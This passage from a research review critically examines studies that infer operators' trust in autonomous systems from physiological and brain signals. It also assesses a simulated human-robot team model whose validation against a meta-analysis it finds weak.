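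*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to estimate trust this way. In a simulated task, 12 people supervised a system that judged whether satellite data showed troop movements. They could check each judgement against images, or leave it unchecked and work on a map. On each of four days, they worked with a different version of the system. Two versions were right 67% of the time and two 84%, and within each pair one gave explanations in terse language and the other in natural language.

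Sensors recorded heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. The computer also logged what participants clicked. The task paused every 45 seconds for participants to rate their trust on a slider, which produced 2,304 ratings. The researchers started with 680 measurements, including answers to questionnaires about personality and background, and used software to select the most useful ones, an average of 320 per model.

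They built the model from five of the six trials in each person's session and tested it on the one they withheld. It explained about 64% of the variation in ratings on the withheld trials, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a good result for people whose other trials were used to build the model. Predictions were worse when the researchers withheld all of a person's data, but they don't report how much worse.

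Even the 64% is weak evidence of how well the sensors detect sudden changes in trust. Some participants rated every system high and others rated every system low, so a model could explain much of the variation by distinguishing between participants. It would be useful to compare the model with one that always predicts each person's average rating for that day. The errors were largest for a participant whose trust swung widely, the kind of operator for whom continuous monitoring would be most useful.

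The possible predictors also included a question, asked after each trial, about how much the participant had relied on the system's recommendation. A vehicle would have to interrupt its squad leader to get such an answer. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could realistically wear all the sensors on operations and hope that one or two would be enough.

Brain signals alone have been harder to interpret. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) recorded ten students' brain activity from 62 points on the scalp. Each student watched a simulated robot arm place coloured cubes on a rack with either 90% or 30% accuracy. The students moved a trust slider whenever they wanted, between 66 and 281 times each in about an hour.

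Bales and colleagues compared measures of signal strength in each brain region with measures of how closely the signals from different regions were synchronized. The synchrony measures generally predicted the ratings better. A set of measures covering the frontal and central regions reduced the error for all ten students. For four of them, though, no set reduced the error by more than 8%, and the published figures imply that errors remained at roughly a quarter of the scale.

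For one student, the error fell by as much as 67%, but mainly because the model based on signal strength had done so badly. The figures imply that this model's typical error was about 0.78, whereas always guessing 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5.

Each student had a separate model, which was tested on a random tenth of that student's own data, so the experiment didn't measure how accurate a model would be for a new person. The test may also overstate the models' accuracy, because a test reading could come from moments before or after a training reading, when trust and brain activity were probably similar.

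In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) measured blood oxygen in the brain before a decision, so this part of their study did not rely on self-reports. Thirty-eight students worked in pairs with a computer agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. The researchers compared the 15 seconds before a student rejected one of the agent's placements by moving its pin with similar periods when nobody moved the pin. A brain area involved in judging other people was more active before rejections when the agent explained itself, and also when it was more reliable.

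Eloy and colleagues conclude that predicting trust from such signals is feasible, but they did not train software to do it. A difference between averages doesn't show how often a prediction about one decision would be right. They also looked at four brain regions, two blood signals and several conditions, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance. A student who trusted the agent might also move a pin because he had seen a better place for it.

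They cite an earlier experiment by Hirshfield and colleagues, in which software trained on brain data detected suspicion with 76% accuracy in people whose data it had not been trained on. But those people were suspicious of a human partner in a survival game, so the accuracy may not carry over to a soldier's trust in a vehicle.

Most of these models are trained on self-reported trust. If participants misunderstand the rating slider or give high ratings to please the researcher, the model learns to predict those inaccurate ratings. Even a perfect prediction of a soldier's rating would not show whether he is about to take the controls or whether his trust is justified.

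### Operators who exist only in software

In a 2026 simulation of human-robot teams, Kalluri varied eight features of the teams and measured how strongly each correlated with trust. Kalluri checked these correlations against averages from a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which combined many earlier studies of trust in robots. Kalluri calls the simulation "empirically validated", but did not check it against the ratings or choices of any particular group of people.

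Four of the eight correlations fell within the ranges from the meta-analysis. The correlation for robot reliability was .59, against a benchmark of .60. The order of the eight from strongest to weakest was also about right. But the correlation between trust and time spent with robots was .06, well below the benchmark of .22, so the simulation failed on the correlation most relevant to how experience changes trust.

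The check was not fully independent either, because Kalluri had used the same meta-analysis to set how fast trust rises and how much more a failure counts than a success. A match with it is therefore weaker evidence for the model than predicting new data would be.

The meta-analysis gave a benchmark in which trust falls 1.50 times as much after failures as it rises after successes. In the simulation, total losses of trust were only 0.31 times total gains. Kalluri suggests that failures were too rare for their greater weight to show, and that trust repair made up for them. Rarity can't explain the runs with 30% reliable robots, which should fail more than twice as often as they succeed. Each failure also counted 1.5 times as much as a success, yet losses in those runs were still only about half of gains. Something other than good performance must have been raising trust. The robots' status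 messages are a likely cause, since more frequent messages raised trust considerably but hardly affected whether tasks succeeded.

A simpler explanation for why the worst robots were trusted most is that Kalluri gave the simulated people different starting levels of trust.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 |
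| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 |

Trust rose more when the robots were more reliable. The unreliable robots still finished with the highest trust and the most reliable ones with the lowest, because the most reliable robots started 50 points behind. The scenarios also differed in other ways, including how much the robots communicated, so reliability may not explain all of the differences in the last column. Oddly, trust rose even with robots that were only 40% reliable.

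Researchers can use a simulation like this to work out what follows from a set of assumptions and to find assumptions that lead to implausible results, but not to establish that soldiers behave as assumed. Kalluri ran one analysis on 2,430 simulated teams. Simulating that many teams makes the averages precise but adds no information about real people.

In the simulation, starting trust still largely determined which teams trusted their robots most after 2,000 steps, representing about 33 hours of work. In Guo and Yang's model, the effect of starting trust fades as successes and failures accumulate. To test this difference, researchers could give two groups of soldiers the same UGV, lead one group to expect a good vehicle and the other a poor one, and record their trust over several weeks. If the gap between the groups barely narrowed, a model that only counts successes and failures would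 be missing something important.
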